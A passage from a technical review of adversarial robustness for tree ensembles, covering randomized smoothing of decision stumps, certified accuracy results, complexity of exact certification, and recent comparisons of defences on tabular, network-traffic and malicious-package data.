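Their remedy is to split each training example between the two sides of a threshold according to its probability of landing there. Consider again the first feature of the eight-point example for robust splitting, with class 0 at 0.10, 0.20, 0.46 and 0.48 and class 1 at 0.52, 0.54, 0.80 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.50 and σ = 0.05, the point at 0.48 counts as 0.66 of a point on the left and 0.34 on the right. Altogether the left side receives 3.44 points of class 0 and 0.56 of class 1. The best leaf value is the share of class 1:

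left leaf value = 0.56 / (3.44 + 0.56) = 0.14

Clean training would have set it to 0. The entropy after the split, computed from the same fractional counts, is 0.58. On the second feature, a split at 0.40 leaves an entropy of 0.45 with or without the noise, because no point is near the threshold. Noise-aware training therefore favours the same feature as robust splitting, although it is designed for random noise rather than an attacker.

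The algorithm trains one stump per feature this way, testing thresholds at intervals of 0.01, and discards stumps whose entropy is too high. Horváth and colleagues prove that the threshold with the lowest entropy and its leaf values together maximise the expected log-likelihood of the labels under the noise. On the breast cancer data, with a test set of only 137 cases, accuracy under noise rose from 26.3% to 100%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 86.1%. Training on randomly drawn noisy copies, the usual approach for neural networks, gave 99.3% accuracy under noise and 75.2% certified accuracy.

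These stumps are trained one by one to perform well on average, but a certificate requires the ensemble to classify a large majority of noisy copies correctly. With σ = 0.25, certifying an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 requires 84% of them to be correct. For an input of class 1, the 16th percentile of the ensemble's output under the noise must therefore exceed 0.5. Horváth and colleagues call this percentile the certifiable prediction and propose two boosting schemes to improve it.

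The first, RobTreeBoost, starts from the independently trained stumps and fits each new one to the gap between the true labels and the current certifiable predictions. Suppose an input of class 1 has a median output of 0.7 and a certifiable prediction of 0.4. The smoothed classifier already classifies the input correctly, but without a certificate, so RobTreeBoost fits the next stump to a gap of 0.6.

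The second scheme, RobAdaBoost, trains 20 stump ensembles one after another. After training each one, it gives more weight to the training examples that the ensemble could not certify at the target radius. The smoothed ensembles then vote, with more weight given to those that certified more of the training data. An attacker can change the outcome only by changing the predictions of members with at least half of the total weight. If three equally weighted members classify an input correctly with radii of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined classifier has a radius of 0.9, because two of the three predictions cannot change within that distance.

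Under ℓ1 noise, noise-aware training chooses thresholds that would be useless on clean data. On the 2s and 6s, pixel values run from 0 to 1, but with uniform noise of up to λ = 2 in either direction, every threshold was below −1 or above 1.9. The noise moves a black pixel (0) to somewhere between −2 and 2, and a white pixel (1) to somewhere between −1 and 3. A black pixel therefore falls below −1 a quarter of the time and a white pixel never does, so a threshold there separates the two well on average over the noise.

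Without noise, all real images are on the same side of each of these thresholds, so the base ensemble gives them all the same label. Its smoothed version still had a certified accuracy of 92.2% at an ℓ1 radius of 1.

### Certified accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ2

The table compares boosted, smoothed stumps with the stumps of Wang and colleagues, whose certified training was the earlier standard for these norms.

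| Task, norm and radius | Accuracy, Wang | Accuracy, smoothed | Certified accuracy, Wang | Certified accuracy, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ℓ1, 1.0 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 64.2% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes, ℓ1, 0.05 | 72.7% | 77.9% | 68.2% | 72.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers, ℓ1, 0.5 | 87.6% | 87.2% | 67.8% | 84.2% |
| MNIST 1s and 5s, ℓ1, 1.0 | 95.5% | 99.3% | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, ℓ1, 1.0 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 66.5% | 94.1% |
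| Breast cancer, ℓ2, 0.7 | 91.2% | 100.0% | 60.6% | 82.5% |
| Sandals and sneakers, ℓ2, 0.4 | 75.5% | 91.0% | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST 1s and 5s, ℓ2, 0.8 | 95.6% | 99.2% | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| MNIST 2s and 6s, ℓ2, 0.8 | 86.3% | 96.3% | 23.0% | 89.6% |

Certified accuracy rose on every task, and ordinary accuracy rose on all but one. Most of the gain came before boosting. On the 2s and 6s under ℓ2, the independently trained stumps reached 89.6%, and boosting added nothing. Boosting helped most on breast cancer under ℓ2, where it raised certified accuracy from 75.2% to 82.5%.

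The ℓ1 rows are the stronger evidence because Wang and colleagues' ℓ1 figures come from a MILP and are exact, so they show that the smoothed stumps are more robust. Their ℓ2 figures come from an approximate verifier that fails to certify some robust inputs. Some of the increase from 23.0% to 89.6% may therefore come from a better proof rather than a more robust model, and no one has computed the exact robust accuracy of the older stumps at that radius.

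Over five different splits of the data, certified accuracies on the images had standard deviations of at most about one percentage point. The small medical data sets varied more. The variation was largest for breast cancer with σ = 4 and an ℓ2 radius of 1, where the average certified accuracy was 15.5% and the standard deviation was 21.5 points.

### Why the radii can't be set beside ℓ∞ results

A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.8 looks larger than the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 in Andriushchenko and Hein's tests on the same digits. But changing all 784 pixels by ε has an ℓ2 length of 28ε, so the ℓ2 certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

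0.8 / √784 = 0.8 / 28 = 0.029

or about seven of the 255 grey levels. Going the other way, an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.3 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.3, since an attacker with a larger ℓ2 budget could spend it all on one pixel. The 89.6% for smoothed stumps and the 96.2% for certified boosted trees at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 are answers to different questions, and neither implies anything useful about the other.

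Smoothed stumps and large-spread forests can be compared at very small ℓ∞ budgets. With σ = 0.25, the independently trained stumps had a certified accuracy of 93.0% on the 2s and 6s at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.017. Calzavara and colleagues' large-spread forest had a robust accuracy of 94% at 0.015, on a different test set. So smoothing can reach similar accuracy at that budget, but it gives no useful guarantee at a budget of 0.3.

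### What exact computation adds to sampling

To isolate the effect of the calculation method, Horváth and colleagues certified the same stumps for the 1s and 5s both exactly and by sampling, with σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 radius | 1,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 1.0 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 78.1% | 79.0% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 65.3% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 12.3% |

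At small radii, 100,000 samples do nearly as well as the exact calculation. At a radius of 2.0, sampling certifies nothing, because even when all the samples agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 here. Under ℓ1 noise, the radius depends linearly on *p*, so values of *p* very close to 1 matter less, and the exact method raised certified accuracy by at most half a percentage point over 100,000 samples. Its main advantages there are certainty and speed, at about 2.5 milliseconds per image.

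The exact method also has a limit on the radius it can certify. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on the 2s and 6s was 73.0% at a radius of 1.5 but zero at 2.0, which is 8σ. Certifying a radius of 2.0 requires *p* to be within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, so rounding errors probably caused the drop. A strict proof would also have to bound those errors.

On these images, the exact calculation raised the average certified radius by a third, from 1.63 to 2.16. Researchers often rank smoothing methods by this average, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that they should stop doing so in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. They prove that, given enough samples, a classifier that always returns the same label can have an arbitrarily large average radius.

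The average also depends heavily on easy inputs, because the ℓ2 radius grows steeply as *p* approaches 1. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius about as much as raising *p* from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and 200 samples per input, in which a constant classifier has a higher average radius than one that is right on 90% of noisy copies of every input. They recommend reporting the distribution of *p* over the test inputs.

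The stump experiments include an example of this. On the 2s and 6s with σ = 4, the ensemble trained on clean data was 51.9% accurate, and its certified accuracy stayed at 51.9% up to a radius of at least 3.5, as it would for a constant prediction. Its average certified radius was 12.2, against 1.65 for the noise-aware ensemble, which was 95.1% accurate. Exact computation makes the problem worse because it removes the cap that sampling places on a constant classifier's radius. The comparison of 1.63 with 2.16 is safer because it uses the same stumps both times.

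### Certificates for numbers and categories together

Many tables mix numbers with categories such as occupation or marital status, and Gaussian noise makes no sense for a category. Horváth and colleagues add noise only to the numerical features and use worst-case analysis for the categorical ones. Each categorical feature gets its own stump, with one output per category. For each stump, the verifier computes the largest drop in score the attacker could cause by switching the category. If the attacker may change *k* categorical features, the verifier adds up the *k* largest drops, as in Wang and colleagues' ℓ0 method for stumps.

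The drop doesn't depend on the noise, so it shifts the distribution of totals by a fixed amount. The verifier computes *p* from the shifted distribution and converts it into a radius for the numerical features.

Suppose we add two stumps that split on categorical features to the three stumps from the first example. Both new stumps are correct and have one vote each. A majority now requires three of the five votes.

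- If the attacker changes no category, one correct numerical stump is enough. The probability is 0.992 and the radius is 1.21.
- If the attacker turns one categorical vote, two numerical stumps must be right. The probability is 0.892 and the radius is 0.62.
- If the attacker turns both, all three numerical stumps must be right. The probability is 0.489, so there is no certificate.

Horváth and colleagues tested such certificates on two data sets, Adult and Credit. Adult contains census data with eight categorical and six numerical features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Credit has 13 categorical and seven numerical features, and the task is to predict the risk of default on a loan. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, which is the average of the two classes' certified accuracies. The ℓ2 radius applies to the numerical features and is measured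 in standard deviations.

| Model and attack | Adult, radius 0 | Adult, 0.5 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, radius 0 | Credit, 0.5 | Credit, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 74.9% | 42.4% | 14.5% | 56.1% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| Both kinds, no category changed | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| Both kinds, one changed | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
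| Both kinds, two changed | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

Adding categorical features makes the models much harder to fool by changing the numerical ones. On the Adult dataset, it raises certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 42.4% to 68.1%. An attack on the numerical features can't change the categorical votes, so it has less effect when those votes make up a larger share of the total. The designer sets that share through the categorical leaf values, which were 0.375 and 0.625 in these tests. Values further from 0.5 would make the model more robust to numerical changes but more vulnerable to categorical ones.

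A constant prediction has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% against any attack, and many entries in the table are lower. If the attacker can rewrite two categories, the Adult model is barely better than a constant prediction at radius 0 and worse at the other radii. On Credit, rewriting a single category reduces balanced certified accuracy to 52.7%. The Credit results also depend on a favourable division of the data. Across five divisions, balanced accuracy averaged 65.3% rather than 74.1% without an attack, and 48.2% with one rewritten category.

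### Single trees

The calculation for stumps needs groups whose outputs are independent under the noise. A single tree of any depth can form such a group. Each leaf is a box, so the probability of landing in it is a product over the features of the probability of landing between the box's two sides:

P(leaf) = product over features of [Φ((upper side − *x*)/σ) − Φ((lower side − *x*)/σ)]

Adding up the probabilities of reaching the leaves with the right label gives *p*. If an ensemble's trees share no features, their outputs are independent and the same dynamic programming works, with one step per tree instead of one per feature. Large-spread ensembles must meet the same condition against an ℓ0 attacker, but ordinary forests violate it.

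Horváth and colleagues describe this extension but report no experiments with it. They think the restriction to stumps matters little in practice, because Wang and colleagues found that deeper trees were less robust under ℓ1 and ℓ2. This evidence is weak, since those ensembles had only five trees and were trained using a loose bound.

For a single tree on yes-or-no features, one can even avoid the general theorem and compute the worst attack on the smoothed classifier exactly. Lee and colleagues did this in their 2019 experiment on molecules. Their noise keeps each feature's value with probability α and flips it otherwise. The probability of the right class at a node then follows from its two branches:

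p(node) = α × p(branch for the actual value) + (1 − α) × p(other branch)

An attacker who flips the feature swaps the two weights. With α = 0.8 and branches that give the right class with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the node gives the right class with probability 0.80, and flipping its feature lowers this to 0.50.

Lee and colleagues allow each feature to appear only once in the tree, so a flip affects a single node, and changes in one branch don't affect the other. An algorithm can therefore work upwards from the leaves, storing the worst probability at each node for every number of flips. With two flips, for example, it compares making both in one branch, one in each, or one at the node and one below it. The result is the true robustness of the smoothed tree under ℓ0. The restriction is severe, but the molecules in their data had 1,024 features, enough for the 1,023 splits in a full tree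 of depth 10.

### Why general ensembles are as hard as counting

When trees share features, a similar shortcut is unlikely to exist, because Kantchelian and colleagues' construction encodes 3-SAT as a tree ensemble. Each variable is a feature that counts as true above 0.5, each clause is a tree, and the score is positive exactly when every clause is true.

Now place the input at 0.5 on every feature and add symmetric noise, such as Gaussian noise. Each variable becomes true with probability one half, independently of the others, so with *n* variables every combination of true and false has the same probability, 1/2ⁿ. The probability of a positive score is then

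*p* = (number of combinations that make every clause true) / 2ⁿ

The clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", for example, fails for only one of the eight combinations, so an ensemble containing only its tree has *p* = 7/8. A fast way to compute *p* exactly for every tree ensemble would therefore give a fast way to count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem. Counting them is complete for #P, the class of counting problems that correspond to the yes-or-no questions in NP. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero, and most researchers believe it is much harder.

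Related results show that limiting the size of the trees doesn't make exact counting easy. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks*, proved that counting the inputs on which a forest's vote is tied is #P-complete even if no tree has more than four leaves, which is the size of the clause trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, consider fixing some features of an input and computing the share of settings of the other features that keep the prediction the same. They show that this is easy for a single tree but #P-complete for tree ensembles, even with trees of constant size.

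This hardness applies to exact answers in the worst case. Estimating *p* to within a percentage point by sampling takes the same number of noisy copies however complicated the ensemble is. Exact calculation may also still be fast for particular trained forests, just as exact verifiers often finish quickly on an NP-complete problem.

Exact computation is also feasible when the number of trees is small, as Bassan and colleagues show for their counting problem. For smoothing, one can take every combination of one leaf from each tree, find the box where the leaves overlap, and add up the probabilities of the boxes with the right prediction. *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022) likewise divides the input space into non-overlapping regions to find the exact probability of a prediction for random forests and XGBoost models. The paper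 studies random disturbances rather than attackers, but with Gaussian noise the same probability would yield a certificate for the smoothed model. The number of regions limits this approach, since two trees with 16 leaves each have at most 256 combinations of leaves, while ten such trees can have about a trillion.

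## How much robustness do the defences add in recent tests?

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and each paper used its own data, budgets and settings. In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared eight ways of training tree ensembles on the same six tabular data sets and used a MILP solver to find each model's exact robust accuracy.

### Eight methods under the same conditions

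Two of the methods are an ordinary random forest and ordinary gradient-boosted trees. Three are forests built by robust splitting, using GROOT, TREANT or the four-case shortcut of Chen and colleagues. Two are boosting methods, one using the same shortcut and the other using the certified training of Andriushchenko and Hein. The last is a forest trained on data with random noise added. Gerlach and colleagues left out adversarial training because they considered it redundant next to robust splitting, although the two gave quite different results in the 2019 experiments.

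They tuned every method's settings, including the budget used in training, for ordinary and robust accuracy together. This matters for the two undefended methods because a forest's depth and number of trees can affect its robustness even if its training doesn't account for an attacker. They allowed each method 48 hours per data set for training, tuning and verification, and repeated the experiment seven times.

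The table gives the median accuracy without an attack, then the median robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget. The budget was chosen so that the best attack would turn a tenth of a plain forest's correct answers into errors.

| Data set and budget | Plain forest | GROOT forest | Four-case forest | Four-case boosting | Certified boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 0.05 | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 95%, 88% | 95%, 87% | 94%, 83% |
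| Ionosphere (radar), 0.04 | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 94%, 88% | 91%, 80% | 92%, 90% |
| German credit, 0.06 | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 74%, 71% | 73%, 70% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult (income), 0.0033 | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |
| Microsoft malware, 0.007 | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 57% | 59%, 46% | 60%, 60% |
| Card fraud, 0.00015 | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 76%, 73% | 74%, 41% | 78%, 78% |

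On the fraud data, the plain forest had 10% accuracy under attack, compared with 76% for GROOT and 78% for certified boosting. On Adult, wine and German credit, tuning a plain forest was enough. No method improved on it by more than one percentage point on Adult or two on wine and German credit. Two points is less than one record in the wine test set and about four of the 200 in the credit test set.

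GROOT, the four-case forest and certified boosting lost at most three points of ordinary accuracy compared with the plain forest. GROOT lost three points on German credit, as did certified boosting on wine. TREANT lost more, six points on wine and four on German credit. Larger budgets might have reduced accuracy more, as they did in the 2019 tests.

The four-case shortcut worked much better in a forest than in boosting. On the fraud data, the forest kept 73% and the boosted model 41%. Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why the shortcut helped so little in boosting.

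### Random noise in the training data

Adding noisy copies of the training points is the easiest defence in the comparison to apply, since it works with any training program, but it was unreliable. On German credit, it raised ordinary accuracy from 73% to 78% but lowered robust accuracy from 70% to 50%. Robust accuracy fell from 86% to 84% on wine and rose from 83% to 88% on the radar data. The three larger data sets have no results because the method ran out of time or had other problems.

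Random noise seldom resembles an attack, so training data with added noise contain few examples of the changes that fool a forest. If an attack must move ten features, each in a particular direction, randomly chosen directions will all be right about once in 1,024 tries. Noise can also spread a feature's values into a gap between the classes, and a deep tree may place new thresholds there. This could explain the drop on German credit, but nobody has tested it.

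A forest trained on noisy data still classifies each input once, without noise, so unlike a smoothed classifier it has no certificate.

### The cost in time

GROOT and the four-case forest took between 0.15 and about 4 seconds to train. Certified boosting took 11 seconds on wine and 47 minutes on the fraud data, where GROOT needed 2.5 seconds. TREANT took 48 minutes on the 351 radar records and did not finish within the time limit on the three larger data sets. It was not the most robust method on any data set where it finished.

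Verification times followed the reverse order. The GROOT and four-case forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, whereas certified boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. Boosted models were generally easier to verify than forests, often by a factor of ten. But the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so Gerlach and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the training method.

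Tuning a model for robust accuracy requires verifying every candidate as well as the final model, so a forest that trains in two seconds but takes minutes to verify is slow to tune. Gerlach and colleagues verified only a small sample of the validation data during tuning to save time.

### Why the fraud result is hard to interpret

The largest gain in the comparison is at the smallest budget. If a feature ranges from $0 to $10,000 and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.00015 equals $1.50. A model that fails under such a small change has a defect, but fixing that defect does not show that the model would withstand a fraudster who can change a payment by $100.

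The plain forest also did much worse than the design intended. The attack budget was meant to let one attack in ten succeed, which would have left the forest with about 69% accuracy. Instead, 87% of attacks on correct answers succeeded, leaving it with 10%. The success rate was also too high on the malware data, at 29%. It was close to the intended 10% on wine and the radar data, and lower on German credit and Adult, at 4% and 1%.

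Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but the way they searched for the budget may explain it. The search stopped when the success rate was close to 10% or when two candidate budgets differed by only about a millionth. Suppose most payments have the value 0 for some feature, and the forest has decisive thresholds at 0.00015. A budget just below 0.00015 would change the forest's classification of almost none of these payments, while one just above it would change almost all of them. No budget would then give a 10% success rate, so the search would stop at the jump.

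If this is what happened, the 66-point gain for GROOT reflects a few badly placed thresholds more than the usual benefit of robust splitting. With a slightly smaller budget, the gain might nearly disappear. Results over a range of budgets would show whether this explanation is correct.

### Would a constant answer do as well?

A classifier that always predicts the more common class has a robust accuracy equal to that class's share of the data at every perturbation budget, because no perturbation can change its prediction. A defended model's robustness is therefore useful only if its robust accuracy exceeds that share.

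The certified trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained on the Pima diabetes data in 2019 have a robust error no better than that of always answering "no diabetes". Their robust error of 35.7% amounts to 55 of the 154 test records. Always answering "no diabetes" would give about 54 errors, because about 35% of the Pima records are positive. The other boosted trees in that experiment did worse.

Without an attack, the certified trees made 42 errors, 12 fewer than the constant answer, but they lost this advantage under attack. Much simpler models kept some of their advantage. Under attack, a single certified stump made 49 errors, five fewer than the constant answer, and three stumps trained with the four-case shortcut made 47, seven fewer. With so few test records, these leads could be partly luck.

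In a two-class task, always predicting the more common class is right for at least half of the data, so any model with robust accuracy below 50% does worse than a constant answer, whatever the class proportions. In the 2025 comparison, the plain forest and both kinds of boosting without a certificate fall below 50% on the malware and fraud data. On fraud, four-case boosting reached 41% robust accuracy, compared with 3% for ordinary boosting, but it was still less accurate under attack than a constant answer.

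The same applies to some of Rajhans and Khawarev's retraining results. Even after retraining, their forest averaged only 0.340 on UNSW-NB15 network traffic, where a constant answer would have scored at least 0.5. Their retrained XGBoost model for phishing addresses scored 0.755, above the 0.5 that a constant answer would have scored, since half of the addresses were phishing.

For the other 2025 figures, the shares of the classes matter:

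- **Radar data.** About 64% of the records belong to the commoner class, so GROOT's 92% is far above a constant answer. Its nine-point gain over the plain forest amounts to about six of 70 test records.
- **German credit.** The data contain 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so a constant answer scores 70%. The most robust model scored 72%.
- **Malware.** The classes are about equally common in the original data. Certified boosting's 60% is therefore 19 points better than the plain forest but only about ten points better than a constant answer.
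- **Adult.** About three quarters of the people in the full data earn $50,000 or less, and resampling made the classes more equal. An accuracy of 85% can't come from a constant answer, but the plain forest did almost as well.

The fraud results are harder to interpret. Certified boosting scored 78% both with and without an attack. A model that gives every payment the same answer would also score the same in both tests, but so would one whose thresholds all lie in wide gaps between the data points. Gerlach and colleagues resampled the classes towards the ratio of their logarithms but do not report the resulting shares. In the original data, about 3.5% of payments are fraudulent. If they applied the rule to the percentages, 78% of the sample would be legitimate, and the certified model would be no better than a constant answer. If they applied it to the numbers of payments, 57% would be legitimate,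 and the model would be about 20 points better.

They hoped that tuning for both ordinary and adversarial accuracy would prevent models from becoming robust by mostly predicting the majority class, but they suspect that this still happened with some ordinary boosted models on the fraud data. Such models would score well under their written definition of adversarial accuracy, which counts every input whose prediction an attacker can't change, even if the prediction is wrong. But none of their adversarial accuracy figures exceeds the ordinary accuracy, so they seem to have counted only correct predictions.

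Reporting robust accuracy separately for each class would remove the doubt. The balanced certified accuracy that Horváth and colleagues used for smoothed stumps does nearly the same.

### The best that any classifier could do

The robust accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer is the lower limit for a useful model. In 2022, Vos and Verwer showed how to compute an upper limit that holds for every kind of classifier.

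Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, two points of opposite classes conflict if they differ by at most 2ε in every feature, because then no classifier can get both right under attack.

Counting all such conflicts would overstate the damage, because one point may conflict with several others. The method instead looks for the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no point appears twice, called a maximum matching. Each pair costs at least one error, and the pairs share no points, so the errors add up:

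robust accuracy ≤ 1 − (number of matched pairs) / (number of points)

Suppose ten points have a single feature and ε is 0.05. The points of class 0 are at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.62, and those of class 1 are at 0.51, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Points of opposite classes conflict if they are at most 0.10 apart, so 0.48 conflicts with 0.51 and 0.55, and 0.62 conflicts with 0.55 and 0.70. All four conflicts involve 0.48 or 0.62, so a matching can contain at most two pairs, such as 0.48 with 0.51 and 0.62 with 0.70. A classifier can be robustly correct on at most one point in each pair, so its robust accuracy on these ten points cannot exceed 80%.

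A stump with its threshold at 0.40 reaches this limit. It misclassifies the points at 0.48 and 0.62, and an attacker can't push any of the other eight across the threshold. Without an attacker, a tree with more thresholds could classify all ten points correctly, but an attacker could easily push points across the extra thresholds.

A sufficiently flexible classifier can always reach the ceiling. By König's theorem, a result about graphs with two groups of points, some set of points as large as the maximum matching includes at least one point from every conflict. Removing them leaves no conflicts, so the classifier can get all the other points right under attack.

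Vos and Verwer used the ceiling to choose budgets. A budget of 0.1 did not lower it at all on a data set about printing faults, so the best achievable score was the same as without an attacker. On a data set of blood donors, the same budget lowered the ceiling to the score of a model that always gives the same answer, which no defence could beat. Comparing defences in either case would reveal little. They therefore picked three budgets per data set that put the ceiling at a quarter, a half and three quarters of its range. On the training data, the best possible trees with one or two levels sometimes came close to the ceiling, which left deeper trees almost nothing to gain.

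A trained model will usually score below the ceiling on test data, because the calculation uses the test labels, which the model has to predict. The ceiling also tends to be too high on small data sets, because a few hundred records may contain hardly any close pairs of opposite classes where a million would contain many.

The 2025 comparison set its attack budgets by how easily an attacker could fool a plain forest, which doesn't show how well a defence could do. On the fraud data, two payments conflict only if they agree to within 0.0003 in every feature. Few pairs are likely to be that close, so the best possible score is probably close to 100%. If so, something other than the attacker keeps the best models at 78%.

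### Undefended models under two kinds of attacker

Other tests from 2026 differ widely on how much protection an undefended ensemble needs. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a random forest and two neural networks to recognise ordinary traffic and 11 kinds of network attack. The forest was the most accurate, at 99.98%. They then altered records to attack one of the neural networks and tested the forest on the same altered records. With a budget of 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell to about 27%. Labelling every record a port scan would have been more accurate, since port scans make up about 36% of the records.

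An attack designed for the forest itself could only have lowered this figure. But the threat model favours the attacker by allowing changes to every feature, including the connection's time and identifier. Attacks in a recorded data set tend to come in bursts, so a forest can learn to recognise them by when they happened. Tiny shifts in the recorded time might then be enough to fool it. If so, the forest's weakness would be partly a result of the chosen features, but Raj and colleagues did not test this.

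Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacker change every feature. On HIKARI-2021, a data set of encrypted traffic, an undefended forest and an undefended XGBoost model had accuracies of 99.8% and 99.9% without an attack. Under Square Attack, their average accuracies over budgets up to 0.3 were 49% and 44%. Half of the records were malicious traffic, so both models did slightly worse than always predicting the same class.

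In November 2026, Zaro restricted the attacker and found almost the opposite. At the largest budget, exact MILP certificates covered at least 98.8% of malicious records for an undefended forest and 99.3% for XGBoost. At a smaller, more realistic budget of 0.2, they covered 99.8% and 100%. The solver checked about 1,000 records in each of five runs and found 55 successful attacks in total.

Several aspects of the test made these certificates possible. The most important is probably that the attacker could not change 40 of the 82 features, including the victim's replies. If 60 of a forest's 100 trees classify a record as an attack based only on the victim's replies, changing the other features cannot alter those 60 votes. Zaro dropped times, addresses and connection identifiers before training, so the models could not rely on them.

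The budget applied to the logarithm of each feature. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker could roughly double or halve a typical value. With 0.5, the attacker could multiply or divide it by about five, so a packet count of 999 could become anything from 199 to 4,999. Changes this large make the certificates more impressive. The solver also had to keep counts as whole numbers and each mean between the corresponding minimum and maximum.

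Zaro's scoring method probably helped too. Each detector raised an alarm whenever a record scored higher than 99% of harmless traffic. For example, if 99% of harmless records get fewer than five "malicious" votes from the forest's 100 trees, an attacker needs more than 95 trees to vote "harmless" to escape detection. Under a simple majority vote, the attacker would need only about half. The drawback is that about one harmless record in 100 sets off an alarm. Fixing the false-alarm rate at 1% also deals with the constant-answer problem, because a detector that flagged everything would have a rate of 100%.

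Requiring related features to agree arithmetically seems to have mattered less. The certificates did not require bytes per second, for example, to agree with total bytes and duration. When Zaro enforced such rules in a separate test with a search attack, the forest's detection rate at the largest budget was 99.7%, compared with 99.8% without them.

Zaro did not test any defences, but under this threat model even a perfect defence could raise the certified detection rate by only 1.2 percentage points for the forest and 0.7 for XGBoost.

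### A defence against attacks on real programs

All these tests change numbers in a table, and the altered record may not correspond to anything an attacker could build. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, avoided this problem by changing actual programs. They trained XGBoost to detect malicious Python packages, then disguised such packages without breaking them, for instance by encoding suspicious web addresses, renaming functions or adding useless code. A search tried combinations of these disguises and kept those that lowered the detector's score.

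Adding disguised packages to the training data made the detector 2.5 times as robust to an attack that used the same kinds of disguise. The gain could be smaller against a new kind. The defence has no certificate, because the possible rewritings of a program have no simple norm or budget.

Montaruli and colleagues also ran the detector with and without adversarial training on 122,398 packages uploaded over 80 days to PyPI, the main public repository for Python. The adversarially trained detector found six more disguised malicious packages, an increase of about 10%, but missed two undisguised ones that the ordinary detector caught. Adversarial training helped much less in daily use than under attack, presumably because few of the real packages had been optimised against this detector.
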